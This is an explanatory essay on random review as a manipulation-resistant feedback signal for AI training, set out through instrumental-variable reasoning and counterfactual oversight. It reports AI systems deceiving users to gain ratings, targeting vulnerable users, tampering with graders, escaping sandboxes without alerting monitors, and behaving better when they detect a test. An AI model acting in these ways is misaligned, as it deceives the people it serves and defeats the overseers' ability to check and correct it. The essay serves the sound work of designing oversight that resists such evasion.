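# Randomized Oversight as a Manipulation-Proof Signal in AI Training

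## Why feedback gets gamed, and what an instrumental variable is

Randomized oversight uses a random draw, such as a coin flip, to decide which of an AI system's actions someone checks or interrupts. Many AI systems are trained on feedback, where people or programs score what the system does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Such a system can raise its score by influencing the feedback instead of doing the work. It has no obvious way to influence a fair coin, so random checks look attractive as a source of feedback that the system cannot game.

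Whether they deliver that is a causal question, and economists and statisticians have developed the theory of instrumental variables to answer questions of this kind. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, dates the theory's beginnings to econometric work of the 1920s. The ideas relevant to AI training are in separate literatures (causal inference, auditing and reinforcement learning), and no published paper appears to have combined them by training a model with random review as an instrument.

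### An assistant rewarded for its ratings

A company wants an assistant to book flights and trains it with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward. The assistant is the *agent*. It takes actions, such as calling a booking tool or writing a message, and its *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. At the end of a conversation, the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Training uses this click as the *reward*, rather than whether the assistant booked the ticket, and adjusts the policy to make the actions that earned a thumbs up more likely.

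Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained such an assistant. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training, and used the same model to simulate the users. The booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. When the assistant mentioned the error, the user tended to give a thumbs down. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was telling users their bookings had succeeded. In other conversations it kept asking for travel details as if the tool had never failed, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

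Another experiment in the same paper shows why this behavior is hard to catch by reading conversations. The assistant played a therapist, and only some of the simulated users would reward it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the trained model identified them from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read a hundred random conversations would see about two of these users. Williams and colleagues also tried having another language model judge conversations and filter bad ones out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model switched to subtler manipulation.

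The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues grant that the simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting. A milder case involved real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that month, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI also wrote that it believed the update's changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the update included several changes, nobody can attribute the whole effect to the clicks.

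Researchers call this behaviour *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward without doing the intended task. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish an output's true value, which developers care about but cannot observe directly, from the proxy reward used in training. Hacking, as they define it, occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that score well on the proxy but have lower true value. The two quantities usually rise together early in training. Under stronger optimization, the model produces unusual outputs that the proxy never measured well, and the two diverge. Wang and colleagues arrange the known cases on a scale from padding and flattery, through invented reasoning and the manipulation of judges, to agents that rewrite the tests or logs used to grade them.

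The far end of that scale is called *tampering*, which means changing the process that produces or records the feedback. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) include among its targets the program that computes the reward, the feedback that trains that program, and the information the program receives about the world. They exclude "gaming" a reward function, where the agent finds a high-scoring shortcut but leaves the scoring process alone. The booking assistant is a borderline case, because it never touches the thumbs-up button but controls what the user believes when pressing it. Everitt and colleagues would probably call that tampering, since they apply the term to social media algorithms that, on one hypothesis, alter their users' moods to collect more likes.

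### Why reviewed cases look worse

Suppose the company now hires overseers. An overseer inspects an action (a *review*) and then judges it (a *verdict*), and training may use the verdict as reward. If the overseer also stops the agent or corrects the booking, that is an *intervention*. After a month, the company compares the reviewed bookings with the unreviewed ones to see whether review helps.

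This comparison can easily have the wrong sign. Suppose there are 1,000 bookings, of which 200 are difficult and 800 are easy. Without review, 40% of the difficult bookings and 80% of the easy ones succeed, and review raises each rate by ten percentage points. Sensible overseers focus on bookings where trouble seems likely, so they review 160 difficult ones and only 40 easy ones. Of the 200 reviewed bookings, 116 succeed, or 58%. Of the 800 others, 624 succeed, or 78%. Review therefore appears to lower the success rate by 20 percentage points, even though it helped in both groups.

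The standard way to describe what went wrong uses *potential outcomes*. Each booking has two: Y(1), the result if an overseer reviews it, and Y(0), the result if nobody does. The effect of review on that booking is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each booking either gets a review or does not. At best, we can estimate an average effect over many bookings, and that estimate is right only if the reviewed and unreviewed bookings would have done equally well under equal treatment. Here they would not have, because difficulty influences both which bookings get reviewed and which succeed. A hidden common cause like this is called a *confounder*.

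(The notation also assumes that a review of one booking leaves the results of other bookings alone. That is harmless for plots of land. It is much less so for an agent that learns from its reviews.)

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) simulates a case where the error runs the other way. A treatment makes 500 imaginary patients worse by about 0.5 units on average, though some benefit. A "perfect doctor", who knows each patient's individual effect, treats only the patients whom the treatment will not harm. Treated patients then do 2.17 units better than untreated ones, so the harmful treatment looks beneficial. A "clueless doctor" flips a coin for each patient and finds a difference of −0.55, which is close to the truth because the choice of whom to treat doesn't depend on any knowledge of the patients.

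Randomization does the same for the bookings. If a coin flip decides which bookings are reviewed, each half of the 1,000 contains about 100 difficult and 400 easy bookings. Apart from chance variation, the reviewed half succeeds 82% of the time and the other half 72%, so comparing them recovers the ten-point effect of review.

Imbens describes two traditions of work on this problem. Statisticians such as Fisher and Neyman began with experiments that assigned fertilizers to plots of land at random. Economists began with people who choose treatments to suit their own aims. People who take a training course, for example, differ from people who skip it even before the course begins. Instrumental variables came out of the economists' tradition, which is a good reason to look there for help with AI agents, since a trained agent is more like a job-seeker choosing a course than a plot of land assigned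 a fertilizer.

### Encouragement designs and the conditions for an instrument

In practice, a coin flip rarely determines completely which tasks get reviewed. Overseers run out of time and skip some selected tasks, and they review some unselected ones when something alarms them. The *assignment* to review is then random, but whether a task is actually reviewed still depends partly on the overseers' judgement.

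In an *encouragement design*, the experimenter cannot impose a treatment and instead randomizes a nudge towards it. Holland (1988), in *Causal Inference, Path Analysis and Recursive Structural Equations Models*, extended the potential-outcomes model to this design, which he treated as the simplest problem involving both direct and indirect causation. The nudge may change the outcome indirectly, by changing who takes the treatment, and may also change it directly, a distinction the rest of the argument relies on.

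Z denotes the draw (1 if it assigns a task to review), D whether a review took place, and Y whether the task succeeded. The draw is an *instrument* for review if it meets three conditions, which *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework* (2020) sets out for medical trials.

*Relevance* means that Z changes D: assigned tasks really do get reviewed more often. The company can check this by counting.

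*Independence* means that Z is unrelated to the hidden causes of success, such as task difficulty. Setting Z by a fair coin flip ensures this.

*Exclusion* means that Z affects Y only through D. In potential-outcome terms, once it is fixed whether a task gets reviewed, its outcome is the same whichever way the coin lands. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this. For example, the condition fails if the agent can tell that a task is up for review and takes more care with it. *Labour by Design* (2022), a survey of the work behind the modern theory, describes a similar problem with a lottery that assigned young men to the military draft at random. Some of those selected might have left the country to avoid service, and their absence could have changed their later earnings even though they never served.

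*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) shows that these conditions can sometimes be met even when subjects respond strategically. It models a university that scores applicants by a formula, and applicants who work on whatever the formula rewards. Family background is the confounder, since it influences both test scores and later college grades. The university varies its formula independently of who is applying, so the formula can serve as the instrument, and it is relevant because applicants game it. On partly synthetic data in which SAT scores had no effect on college grades, ordinary regression wrongly found an effect, and the instrumental method did not.

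But the result depends heavily on the model's assumption that applicants' effort can affect their college grades only through the attributes that the university measures. Harris and colleagues point out that the formula is no longer a valid instrument in an earlier model by Shavit and colleagues, where people can also change unmeasured attributes that affect the outcome. An AI agent does a great deal that nobody records, so its situation seems much closer to Shavit's model.

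### A worked example

Return to the overseers and let a coin assign half of 1,000 tasks to review. Assume that the company measures success from the airline's own records, for all 1,000 tasks, and not from the users' ratings. (With ratings as the outcome, the same arithmetic would give the effect of review on ratings, and the company would be back where it started.)

| | Assigned to review | Not assigned |
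|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 500 |
| Reviews that took place | 400 (80%) | 50 (10%) |
| Successful tasks | 350 (70%) | 315 (63%) |

The *intention-to-treat effect* is the effect of being assigned to review, whether or not the review took place. It is 70% minus 63%, or 7 percentage points. The *first stage* is how much the coin flip changed the share of tasks actually reviewed, which is 80% minus 10%, or 0.70. The effect of review itself is the intention-to-treat effect divided by the first stage, or 7 / 0.70 = 10 percentage points. In task counts, the coin flip produced 350 extra reviews and 35 extra successes, which is one extra success for every ten extra reviews.

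In general notation the ratio is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]),

where E[Y | Z = 1] stands for the average outcome among assigned tasks, and so on. It goes by the name of the *Wald ratio*, after a 1940 paper by Abraham Wald that dealt with a different problem, regression on badly measured variables.

To see why it works, suppose that review adds the same amount, b, to every task's chance of success. Independence means that the two halves would have done equally well without any reviews, and exclusion means that the coin affects success only through reviews. The gap in success between the halves therefore equals b times the gap in review rates, so 0.07 = b × 0.70. Dividing gives b = 0.10. This step needs relevance because, as *Bridging Methodologies* (2024) notes, the ratio is undefined when the denominator is zero. If the effect of review varies from task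 to task, the ratio gives the average effect among *compliers*, the tasks that are reviewed if the coin assigns them to review and not otherwise, provided that no task would get the opposite of its assignment whichever way the coin fell.

An overseer used their own judgement, not the coin, to skip 100 assigned tasks and review 50 unassigned ones. Dropping those 150 tasks and comparing the rest therefore makes difficulty a confounder again.

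The ratio adds little evidence beyond the intention-to-treat estimate. With 500 tasks in each half, a 95% confidence interval for the intention-to-treat effect runs from about 1 to 13 points. Dividing by 0.70 scales up both the estimate and the interval, which then runs from roughly 2 to 18 points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* makes the general point that the two analyses give the same qualitative answer, so dividing can't establish an effect of review when the data don't show an effect of assignment.

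Imbens reprints the counts from an experiment by McDonald, Hiu and Tierney (1992), who sent letters to randomly chosen physicians urging them to vaccinate patients against influenza. Among the 2,861 patients, 8.5% of those who got the vaccine later went to hospital for flu-related reasons, the same share as among those who did not, so on a plain comparison the vaccine looks useless. But the letter raised vaccination from 18.9% to 30.8% and lowered hospitalization from 9.3% to 7.8%. The Wald ratio is therefore −1.5 / 11.8, a reduction of about 12 points for patients who got the vaccine because of the letter.

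That is a suspiciously large effect when only about 9% of patients went to hospital at all. It could be chance, because sampling variation can easily produce a 1.5-point gap in groups of this size. Imbens raises another possibility, that physicians who received the letter also did other things to protect their patients. In that case exclusion fails, and the ratio wrongly attributes the whole gap to the vaccine. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. Either way, the small first stage, 0.12 here against 0.70 in the invented example, magnifies any error in the numerator.

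### Two uses of a random draw

People who propose random checks on AI systems may have either of two quite different things in mind.

A draw can serve as a *sampling rule*, which picks the actions that overseers review. Suppose it selects 200 of 10,000 bookings, and overseers check them against the airline's records and find 24 false confirmations. Then about 12% of all 10,000 are probably false, give or take 4 or 5 percentage points. This inference requires only that every booking has a known chance of selection, that overseers actually review the selected bookings, and that the agent could not have known the result of the draw when it acted. It needs no exclusion restriction or theory of compliers, because it estimates the verdicts overseers would have reached if they had reviewed everything, not the effects of review.

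A random draw used as an *instrument* helps to infer the effect of something that nobody randomized. In the worked example, the coin decided who was assigned to review, but the company wanted to know the effect of review itself. Imbens says that random assignment by itself justifies conclusions only about the effect of assignment. Any further conclusion requires additional assumptions, whose credibility has to be argued case by case. *Labour by Design* likewise separates the statistical assumption of random assignment from substantive assumptions such as exclusion. A developer can guarantee random assignment by using a good random number generator, but the substantive assumptions concern how the agent and the overseers behave.

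Random checks are appealing in both uses because the agent cannot influence the draw. In Everitt and colleagues' framework, an agent has an "instrumental goal" (a term unrelated to instrumental variables) to bring about an event only if its actions can cause the event and the event in turn raises its reward. The agent's actions cannot cause a coin to land heads, so no amount of training will teach it to influence the draw. In this sense the draw is manipulation-proof. The agent can still influence the verdict, which comes after the action and depends on what the agent lets the overseer see. An overseer who reads only the chat, without the tool's error message, will approve the false booking confirmation just as the user did, even if a fair coin chose that conversation for review.

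## What a random draw guarantees

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using a draw of this kind in a scheme he named *counterfactual oversight*, meant for a system that makes far more decisions than people could review. Whenever the system needs human feedback on a decision, it flips a coin that has a tiny probability of landing heads. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000. The system consults a person only if the coin lands heads. That person gets the relevant context and may reply long after the decision. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts the feedback the person would give if consulted and uses that prediction to decide what to do.

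If the flight-booking company ran a million bookings this way, overseers would review about ten of them. They could spend a day on each, or convene a committee, because no customer is waiting for their answer. Christiano gives two reasons for not cutting the number to zero: overseers need practice, and the system needs examples from which to learn their judgement. (Reviews this rare also carry little statistical information, which is a separate cost.)

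According to Christiano, if the system predicts people well, any remaining failure is either a prediction error or one that would also have occurred with a person supervising each decision.

### The formal guarantee

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano restates the scheme in ordinary machine learning terms. Developers normally collect labelled examples, train a system on them and deploy it. The examples then go out of date, or they contain accidental patterns that do not hold in the real world. Counterfactual oversight deals with both problems by continuously training on a random subset of live cases, which are chosen and labelled after the system has acted. Christiano writes that as long as the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, there is "a formal guarantee" that the training cases do not noticeably differ from the rest.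 A system that behaves well on the cases people check must therefore behave well on the others.

The reasoning takes only a few lines. Let X stand for everything the system can observe when it acts, A for its action, and Z for the draw, with Z = 1 if the draw selects the action for review. The system cannot predict the draw if Z is statistically independent of X and A together. In that case

P(X, A | Z = 1) = P(X, A | Z = 0),

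which means that every combination of situation and action is equally common among the selected cases and the others. To be honest under review and dishonest elsewhere, the booking assistant would need some feature of X that differs between the two groups, and there is none.

Drawing after the act is the simplest way to meet the condition, because until then there is no result for the system to find. An earlier draw would work equally well in theory, but someone would have to keep the result secret. Overseers who want to stop an action, and not merely grade it, have to draw after the system commits to the action and before the action takes effect.

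Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever really needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for this, and expects simpler methods to work in most cases. That is surely right for a system that sorts photographs, but a secure generator seems worth the small extra effort when a model reasons about whether someone is testing it.

Even when its condition holds, the guarantee concerns frequencies, so it offers little protection against a harmful action that the system takes only once. If people check one case in 100,000, they will almost certainly not review that action. The guarantee also covers only the cases people draw from, and only while they keep drawing.

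### Hiding the answer instead of checking it

Stuart Armstrong developed a similar device to address a different worry. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. It might persuade them to release it, or predict a company's success so convincingly that investors make the prediction come true.

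Their *counterfactual oracle* gives its answer, and then, with some small probability, an *erasure event* occurs. If it does, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the true outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with zero reward, and people read its answer only afterwards. This is the reverse of Christiano's scheme, in which people look at the cases that the coin selects.

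Suppose the question concerns a quantity F, the oracle answers o, and the reward after an erasure E is −(F − o)². The oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × E[−(F − o)² | E].

After an erasure, nobody reads o, so o cannot affect F. The best answer is therefore o = E[F | E], the average value F would take if nobody saw the answer. The oracle gains nothing by crafting an answer to manipulate its readers, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

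Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a toy problem with 26 fictional companies, whose profits would be 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a prediction. If a prediction was published, the company instead earned 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The oracle, a small neural network, learned only from cases where its prediction was erased. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on the published ones. For a company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the correct prediction under erasure is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8.

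That error comes with the design, because users learn what would have happened if they had not asked. But an oracle trained on the published cases could settle on a self-confirming answer, which for the same company is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle would look perfectly accurate, but its answer would inflate the company's profit by three-quarters.

In the causal diagram of *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the oracle loses its incentive to influence the world because its reward doesn't depend on the actual world, where people read its answer. A variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so none has to happen in reality.

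The connection with Christiano's scheme was easy to miss because the two had different names. Dai (2019) explained the connection in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The system learns by *supervised training*, which compares its output with a correct answer, the *label*. It keeps learning while in use, and a random draw decides which episodes it learns from. An erasure means that the draw has picked this episode for training.

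Dai adds that the system's output must not influence the label, a condition developers usually take for granted. People may look at the question while they prepare the label, but not at the system's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke set similar restrictions. For example, after an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

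An oracle can meet this condition because its answer can stay unread in a protected file. The booking assistant cannot meet it because its output is a message to a customer or an order to an airline, and its job is to change some of the facts people will later use to judge it.

### What "manipulation-proof" can mean

Calling a random check manipulation-proof can mean that the agent cannot influence the draw, that it cannot predict the draw, or that it cannot influence the verdict except by doing better work. A secure source of randomness supports only the first two claims.

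A draw can be beyond the agent's influence and still be predictable. If the company picks Monday's reviews by lottery and posts the list where the assistant can read it, the assistant can't change the list, but it can choose to be honest only on the listed bookings. An agent can also affect which actions reach a reviewer without predicting the draw, if it learns that an action has been selected and can still withdraw it and start again. Using a generator outside the agent's reach and drawing only once, after the agent has acted, prevents both problems.

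The verdict is another matter. Suppose the draw selects each action with probability p, whatever the action is. The reward is the verdict V(a) if someone reviews action a, and zero otherwise. The expected reward of the action is then

p × E[V(a)].

Random review multiplies every action's expected reward by the same review probability, p, so the action with the highest expected reward is the same as under full review. For example, if false confirmations win approval 90% of the time and honest error reports 30% of the time, reviewing 1% of conversations gives expected rewards of 0.009 and 0.003. Training still favours false confirmations by three to one, the same ratio as under full review.

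Verdicts can be wrong even when someone checks everything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes recent tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models tried to escape a *sandbox*, a simulated environment that restricts what they can do, while a program monitored their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. These figures come from a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

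The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to go ahead, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. But the monitor was already watching the runs where it missed an attempt, so a better way of choosing which runs to watch would not have helped.

Armstrong and O'Rourke protect the verdict by isolation. Their argument holds only if nothing the oracle outputs can manipulate the automated system that scores it, and they state this as a condition. The random draw makes the isolation practical, since most answers can still go to people.

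### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) offers more precise terms for what protecting the verdict would require. It studies an agent that learns what its reward should be while already trying to maximize that reward. This gives the agent an incentive to steer the feedback it gets from people.

They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Write h for everything the agent has done and seen, and μ for a possible environment. The process is uninfluenceable if

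P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments,

for some fixed rule P(R | μ) that links environments to reward functions R. The agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

A weaker condition is for the process to be *unriggable*, which means that, from any point on, the agent's choice of policy cannot change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probability. The agent may still be able to affect which reward function it gets in individual cases.

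In one example, a child chooses which parent to ask about a career, then becomes a banker or a doctor depending on the answer. Becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1.

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing a parent | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal chances | Reveals an answer that was already fixed | Uninfluenceable |
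| Each "banker" or "doctor" with equal chances, independently | Keeps the odds even, but decides the career whenever the parents disagree | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Mother certainly "banker", father certainly "doctor" | Decides the career | Riggable |

Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a small grid on which a simulated agent walks to a parent, some money or a stethoscope, losing 0.1 reward per step. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to hear her answer before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 instead of a possible 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and went straight for the money. It valued this at 4.9 because, without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, but the correct value was −0.1.

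In the intermediate case, with two independent parents, the loss is smaller but still substantial. The agent asked the father, who stood nearer, and expected to earn 5.2. It earned only 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer, which the experimenters had chosen as the correct one. An agent built to follow what the mother would say earned 5.0.

Another of their examples uses a fair coin to decide whether an agent plays White or Black at chess. The agent is supposed to be rewarded for winning, but before the flip it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that a win for White is rewarded is one half whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. It reverses what the designers wanted without influencing or predicting the coin.

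Random review resembles that game if the agent can affect how a selected action is judged. An agent that hides the booking tool's error message changes how the overseer's approval depends on what the agent did, even though it doesn't affect which actions are drawn. An uninfluenceable version would judge the booking by something the agent cannot alter, such as the airline's own records if the agent has no way to change them.

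Armstrong and colleagues also give a general recipe for making a learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent is told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, so it can write its own. It would gain nothing by doing this if it were told instead to maximize the reward people would have written had they never turned it on. They describe the counterfactual oracle as a version of this idea.

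The recipe limits human oversight. According to the paper, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But human oversight is useful largely because people can change their minds about what they want when they see what the system does. If the agent cannot influence the standard at all, people have to get it right mostly in advance.

### Physical graders and later episodes

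In the original post, Dai wrote that reward hacking "can't happen" if the output is isolated and a secure grader only measures a distance. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this is a large assumption, because the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so what it computes is not causally independent of the oracle's predictions. Turner argued that even if developers make the grader very hard to hack, they are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them, which is the same problem people face when they try to keep an AI in a box. Dai asked in reply whether these precautions would not at least greatly reduce the risk.

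Christiano answered that *gradient descent*, the method that adjusts a network's parameters after each scored episode, will not optimize for hacking the grader. He granted that a model that got a perfect score by hacking the grader would stop receiving updates, but said the same is true of a model that tampers with training in any other way. He therefore saw this as a question of *inner alignment*, which is whether the trained model pursues the goal that training was meant to instil.

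Dai then worked out why that is hard. One model might try to bring its answer close to the label, and another might try to make the grader report a low error. The two behave identically in every episode without hacking, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them. Even the first model could do harm by changing the label to match its answer. A safe model would have to act as if it had no causal influence on the label even when it did, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Dai added a note to the post about this change of mind.

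Christiano's reply is convincing for supervised training, where the update comes from a formula that treats the label as given, but much less so when training uses verdicts as reward. Receiving reward after lying was enough to teach the booking assistant to lie, even without hidden goals.

Another commenter, Ofer, worried about later episodes. Drawing episodes at random is supposed to make the model do well in the present episode, in case the draw selects it. A model that cared about future episodes might sacrifice the present one. Ofer imagined a training method that scrambles the network's parameters after each failure and keeps them after each success. If it ran for long enough, this method would tend to leave a model whose behaviour secures success in every future episode.

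Christiano replied that such a method optimizes total performance and that he would not call it episodic. He said that most commonly used algorithms converge at least roughly on optimizing reward within each episode. Dai argued similarly that a gradient computed from one episode should lead away from parameters that hurt that episode to benefit later ones. Ofer came to agree about gradient descent but thought the worry might still apply to evolutionary algorithms.

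Evan Hubinger was less reassured, arguing that training might more easily produce models that look beyond the episode, even if nothing in the training rewards them for it. He thought this was most likely where the boundary between episodes is messy, for example when a system's actions in the real world affect what it meets next. Christiano's argument concerns what the training method selects for, so it does not rule this out.

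In 2019 this was speculation about models that did not exist. By November 2026, *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) could cite two reports of models reasoning about their own training. Apollo, which tests AI systems, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 considered, without being prompted, how its actions could change its later behaviour through training. Anthropic's documentation shows Mythos 5.2 reasoning in detail about how a common reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens particular behaviours. A model can reason about its training without acting to steer it, and an unpredictable draw still makes reviewed and unreviewed behaviour match. But a model that wanted to protect its goals could behave well on every action while the draws continue, then behave differently once they stop.

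### Whether models can tell a check from real work

An agent can predict a review without cracking the random number generator if it finds some sign that people will examine the task in front of it. Evidence that models pick up such signs has grown quickly since 2025. A talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed some of the internal features that had become stronger during alignment training. When they suppressed the one for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on suspecting a test.

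Early in 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reported cases where the model recognized the web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. In June 2026, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. According to 凤凰网科技, in 96% of runs in AISI's tests, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

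*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's announcement, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

The 96% figure counts runs in which the model *considered* the possibility. All of those runs were tests, so the figure doesn't show that the model can predict reviews. For that, the model would also have to raise the question less often when nobody is testing it. Its suspicion can also be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5, an earlier model, attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test it was taking. In re-runs, it frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that such people were simulated.

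Evidence on how much suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When the experimenter added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

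In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' choices in safety tests with similar choices in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true objective or a false one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, since the line that peralice added hints at what the benchmark measures.

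The size of the effect in Mythos 5.2 is unknown. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much.

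Nearly all of this evidence comes from *constructed* tests, which people write to see what a model will do. Such tests contain cues that they are tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how strong these cues are by showing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking it to classify each one as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the records from real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it recognized the tests by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

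Those rates show the value of an unpredictable draw. Suppose that constructed tests make up 1% of a model's tasks, and that the model flags 99% of the tests and 5.38% of the real work. Only about one in 9,400 unflagged tasks would then be a test. If the model behaved well only on flagged tasks, it would misbehave on about 95% of its real work, but its developers would see bad behaviour in only 1% of their tests.

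Suppose the developers drop the tests and instead select 1% of the real work at random, after the model has acted. The model still flags 5.38% of its tasks, but those tasks are no more likely than the others to be selected. If the reviewers judged correctly, they would find bad behaviour in about 95% of the cases they looked at. A cleverer model would be no better at evading them, because the work contains no information about the draw. The same would be true of a model that suspected a test 96% of the time, if it was equally suspicious on all its real work.

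The same OpenAI team tested a compromise for unreleased models. They took the opening of a real conversation and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. Simulation is harder when an agent uses tools, because someone has to imitate the files and services the tools would have accessed.

Random samples of real work contain only what happens to come up, so they can miss rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Constructed tests do not have this weakness, because developers design them to put a model in rare and dangerous situations. However, those are the situations that look least like ordinary work.

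Reviewing real work can also give the agent cues that it is being reviewed. A reviewer who watches live may slow the agent down, and one who asks it questions afterwards reveals that the draw has selected its action. The agent then no longer has to predict whether it will be reviewed, and if it can still edit a log or explain away an error, it can influence the verdict directly. The booking company would do better to copy the tool's log and the airline's record for every booking at the moment the assistant acts, and to flip the coin only once the assistant can't change the copies.

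## What a randomized intervention measures

Flipping the coin only after the assistant has acted prevents the assistant from influencing the result. But while an overseer's decision to stop a booking is evidence that something looked wrong, a stop decided by a coin flip is no evidence either way. Everything the company learns therefore has to come from the verdict or from what happens later.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 bookings are bad, and an overseer who watches them all stops 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Of the 105 bookings stopped, 60 are bad, or 57%. If a weighted coin chose which bookings to stop and also stopped 105, ten or eleven of them would be bad on average, the same 10% as in the whole set. An agent that lost reward at every stop could learn which bookings to avoid from the overseer's stops, but not from the random ones. The random sample is much better for estimating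 how many bookings are bad, though, because most of the bookings the overseer stops are bad.

Tax authorities face the same trade-off. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) measured it on US Internal Revenue Service audit records from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, an algorithm picked 600 of more than 10,000 tax returns, received the amount each audit had recovered, and estimated the average recovery across all the returns.

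| Selection rule | Tax recovered | Audits that found almost nothing | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform lottery | $12.7M | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted misreporting | $43.6M | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Lottery weighted by predicted misreporting | $41.5M | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

The weighted lottery gives riskier returns a higher chance of an audit while still allowing an estimate of the total across all returns. Auditors record every return's chance of selection and divide each audited amount by that chance, a correction known as *inverse-propensity weighting*. An audited return that had a one-in-fifty chance of selection then counts as fifty returns. The estimate is noisy because a few such returns can swing the total.

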